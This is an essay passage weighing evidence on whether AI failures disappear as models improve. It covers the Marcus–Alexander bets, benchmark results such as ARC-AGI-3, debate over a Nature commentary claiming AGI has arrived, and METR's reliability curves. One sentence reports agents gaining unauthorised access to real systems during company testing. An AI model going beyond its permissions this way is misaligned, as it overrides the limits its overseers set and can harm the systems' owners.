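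In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered that he had called the failures evidence, not proof. He put the probability that AI needed a paradigm shift, meaning something beyond scaling up existing designs, at 90 per cent, and took Alexander's figure to be 60 per cent. For a shift towards combining networks with explicit symbols and rules, the figures were 80 per cent for Marcus and 34 per cent for Alexander. Marcus promised to admit on video that he had been wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh.

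Neither of these predictions has been settled, but Alexander also bet a reader called Vitor that by June 2025 a model would draw at least three of five prompts correctly, with ten tries at each. One prompt was for a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander describes how the models did.

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
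| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | A team of professional raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | The same firm |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the bet's official judge |

In September 2022 he had counted three correct prompts and declared victory, but the raters disagreed. He was right that the errors would go away, but it took about three years rather than the few months he had expected. The rules were also generous, since a model that gets one picture in five right has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). This matters less for the final result, because ChatGPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try.

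In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but did not concede that models had mastered combining parts into wholes. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

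Better evidence of progress comes from Davis, Marcus's co-author. His *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated 17 earlier experiments, including those where the model had previously succeeded. He allowed the model three tries and described its mistakes after each one. Eleven of the experiments had failed in November 2024, and only four of those still failed eight months later. The model could now draw a rabbit with four ears, but not an aeroplane with an eagle's wings in place of its own. Davis had first tried these prompts on image models in 2022, so being public for two years had not been enough to make the eleven failed prompts work by November 2024.

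The psychologist Steven Pinker, who debated the question with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson the same year, drew a different conclusion from the models' limits. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do, but argued that it only extrapolated text, whereas people use language to express and recognise intentions. He wrote that this was why nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. Pinker may still be right about intentions, but lawyers now use language models for drafting, so a lack of intentions did not rule out that use.

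Besides scaling up GPT-3, however, developers added human ratings, rewards that were checked automatically, written reasoning and tools. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, one commenter defended the claim that scaling up the training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. Another answered that current models handle all the old GPT-2 examples perfectly well. They may both be right. For predicting what models will be able to do next year, whether the errors will go away matters more than whether scale or some new method removes them.

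### What the newest models have done

ARC-AGI-3, a test published in March 2026, measures how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. The best score that month was 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which the test's organisers use for every developer. It scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that other developers cannot use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra solved 96 per cent of the levels more efficiently than the human baseline, and took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average.

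Only the score with the standard harness allows a fair comparison with other models. But a customer who buys the model and the harness together gets their combined abilities, so the higher score also helps in judging possible effects. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, warned that neither score proves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do almost any mental task a person can. The test's puzzles are closed worlds where the same action always has the same result.

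The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is good evidence for the premise that failures disappear. In March, a critic could have cited a score near zero on a test that people find manageable, but the argument would have been out of date within six months.

In mathematics, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. These are the company's claims about its own product. Computer-checked proofs, like those of Erdős Problem 728 and the Riemann hypothesis, are better evidence. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, though it may have had a great deal of human help.

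Agents have also gained access to real systems without permission while companies were testing them. Such an incident shows both capability and error, because the agent was competent enough to get in but went beyond its task by trying.

Marcus reviewed Astra more favourably than earlier models. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, he noted that users were posting "the usual ridiculous errors" within hours. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the new model impressive and claimed a victory for himself. He had campaigned for years for systems that build symbolic models of the world, and Astra, while solving puzzles, wrote compact symbolic notes about the state of the level and what each control did.

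Whether this vindicates Marcus depends on where the notes came from. Alexander had predicted that successful systems would not need people to deliberately add symbolic machinery. If Astra learned to write such notes in training, Marcus was right that symbols are useful, but Alexander was right about how models would get them. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has published little about how the system works. Marcus calls the lack of detail disappointing, and says the most important unanswered question is how robust the ability is.

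### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

The objection from capabilities does not require that models be intelligent. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher and data scientist David Danks went further and argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards.

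They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. It requires breadth, meaning ability in areas as different as mathematics and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking, because no person is perfect and other kinds of mind may be possible.

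Chen and colleagues also don't think a single test can settle the matter. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation at the level of Turing's test, in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time. The next is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers. They infer intelligence from this evidence, just as we infer it in other people without looking inside their heads.

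They then reply to the critics.

- **Stochastic parrots.** If models only recombined patterns from their training text, they should fail at truly new problems. The commentary's evidence from olympiads counts against this, since olympiads set new problems every year.
- **World models.** Having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, which models can do.
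- **Bodies.** We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice, and was no less intelligent for it.
- **Goals.** The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when someone asked it a question. A system that always answered accurately would be intelligent even if it never started anything by itself.
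- **Errors.** People have false memories and biases too, and we don't deny them intelligence for it.

The reply about world models is the least satisfactory. A system could use many local rules to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, without having the coherent internal structure that critics have in mind. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Ali Hasan added that the reply conflicts with Searle's Chinese room, which the commentary does not address. The man in the room could also answer such questions.

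The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the most thorough reply in the same discussion. He argues that a large enough lookup table, like the one Block imagined, could do any task that consists of typed questions and answers, yet nobody would call it intelligent. When we judge other people intelligent, we rely not only on their answers but also on knowing that they have human brains and went to school, and we assume that they aren't looking things up on a phone. Maudlin compares this to seeing an apple in a shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation apples. He therefore thinks we aren't biased if we demand more evidence from a machine than from a person, because we know that engineers built the machine to produce such answers.

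Maudlin is right that how a system produces an answer affects what the answer shows, as with the model that always recommends driving to the car wash. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system with good answers can be much smaller than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Researchers have found processes inside models, such as the two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, that are quite unlike a table of stored answers. By his own standard, these should count in the models' favour.

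His argument also doesn't undermine the first premise of the objection from capabilities. Although an imitation apple can't be eaten, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if imitation intelligence produced it.

Other philosophers criticised particular steps. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do and then accuse critics who mention bodies of being too focused on people. Some human tasks involve controlling movement, so a disembodied alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Will Conner thought general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals in new situations, and that the example of the Oracle of Delphi illustrates the opposite view but gives no argument for it. He also objected that the usual reason for requiring a body is that a system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings,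 which Hawking did all his life.

Elisa Freschi argued that models make different mistakes from people, so it is misleading to use "hallucination" for both. She added that models need vastly more language than a child does. Chen and colleagues compare this to two chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach a level that the other reached in one. Freschi replied that such a large difference suggests the child recognises patterns while the model depends on sheer quantity. The chess comparison works well for judging how strong a player is now, but less well for judging how quickly the player would pick up a new game, and many people count that ability as part of intelligence.

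Kenny Easwaran questioned whether people have general intelligence at all. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, one that can do whatever any other computer can, but Easwaran was not convinced that Turing would have applied the idea to intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the commentary for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same, and calls the question itself the bigger problem.

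The same difficulty returned with the launch of Astra, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Marcus also said that Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria on his own list, but this disagreement over the definition of AGI does not change what Astra can do.

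Salvaggio argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that the commentary reasons in a circle. Turing proposed humanlike conversation as a sign of thought, but companies have since trained models to produce that sign, so it can't serve as independent evidence. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law, but the exam can't show that it does, particularly as the model doesn't value truth the way a lawyer should.

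The circularity is a real problem for conversation, where people are the judges and training rewarded what people like, but it is much less of a problem for a proof or a program. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. He also says that models can be useful, so he doesn't dispute the premise that effects depend on abilities. He attributes those abilities to language and to the people who write the prompts and interpret the replies. That explanation fits a lonely user who feels consoled by a chatbot better than it fits a proof that a computer accepts without interpreting anything.

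### Evidence that capability falls short in use

Critics have a stronger reply when they leave intelligence aside and question what the test results show. Their first concern is that the training data may include the test questions or similar ones. The problems may therefore not have been new to the model, which weakens the premise that success shows an ability. This is a good objection to scores on public tests and to Alexander's five pictures. In his earlier test, Alexander guarded against this problem by pairing each of Marcus's prompts with a similar one of his own, and the model did equally well on those. The objection has little force against solutions to open problems.

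Marcus also suspects that Astra, like other recent models, does best in areas where a program can check the answer, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. This is a guess, but training uses automatically checked rewards, which is a good reason to believe it. No comparable check exists for the advice a manager gives a struggling employee. If he is right, a model's success at mathematics is real but is weak evidence of its ability at management, and failures in unchecked areas may last longer than the premise about disappearing failures implies.

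The success rate matters too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. The lengths depend greatly on how reliable the model has to be. METR fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To illustrate, suppose h is four hours and b is 1.

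| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes |

The task lengths METR reports at 80 per cent success are likewise much shorter than those at 50 per cent. A model that can do four-hour tasks at 50 per cent success would fail about half of them. Such failures limit the ability's effects in jobs where failure is expensive, which are most of the jobs an employer cares about, though they don't show that the ability is missing. They limit attackers less, because attackers can try again.

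Long research tasks raise a related doubt, because people have often had to step in when a model got stuck. Business Today reports OpenAI's claim that Astra can do longer coding work with less human intervention, but that could still mean some intervention. When a person and a model succeed together, the result shows what they can do as a pair. Crediting the model alone, as people might with the Riemann hypothesis, weakens the premise about new problems. What the pair can do may still be what matters for the effects on the world, since most use will involve a person working with a model.

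Even a capable model may add little to what a beginner can do. In a laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, novices who had a model's help did not do significantly better than those without it. This is the most direct evidence against inferring practical effects too quickly from test scores. A model may describe a procedure perfectly, but it can't do the physical work for someone who lacks the practical skill.

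Bowman's three questions also apply to this trial. The models that failed to help were general-purpose chatbots, they were well behind the best models of late 2026, and nobody had designed the tasks to trick them. The lack of trick tasks makes the result more convincing than most of the failures that critics cite, but the age of the models makes it a weak guide to what a novice could do with a current one. "Not significantly better" is also compatible with a benefit too small for the trial to detect. Only a new trial with newer models could establish whether this failure has disappeared, as GPT-2's error about the trophies did.
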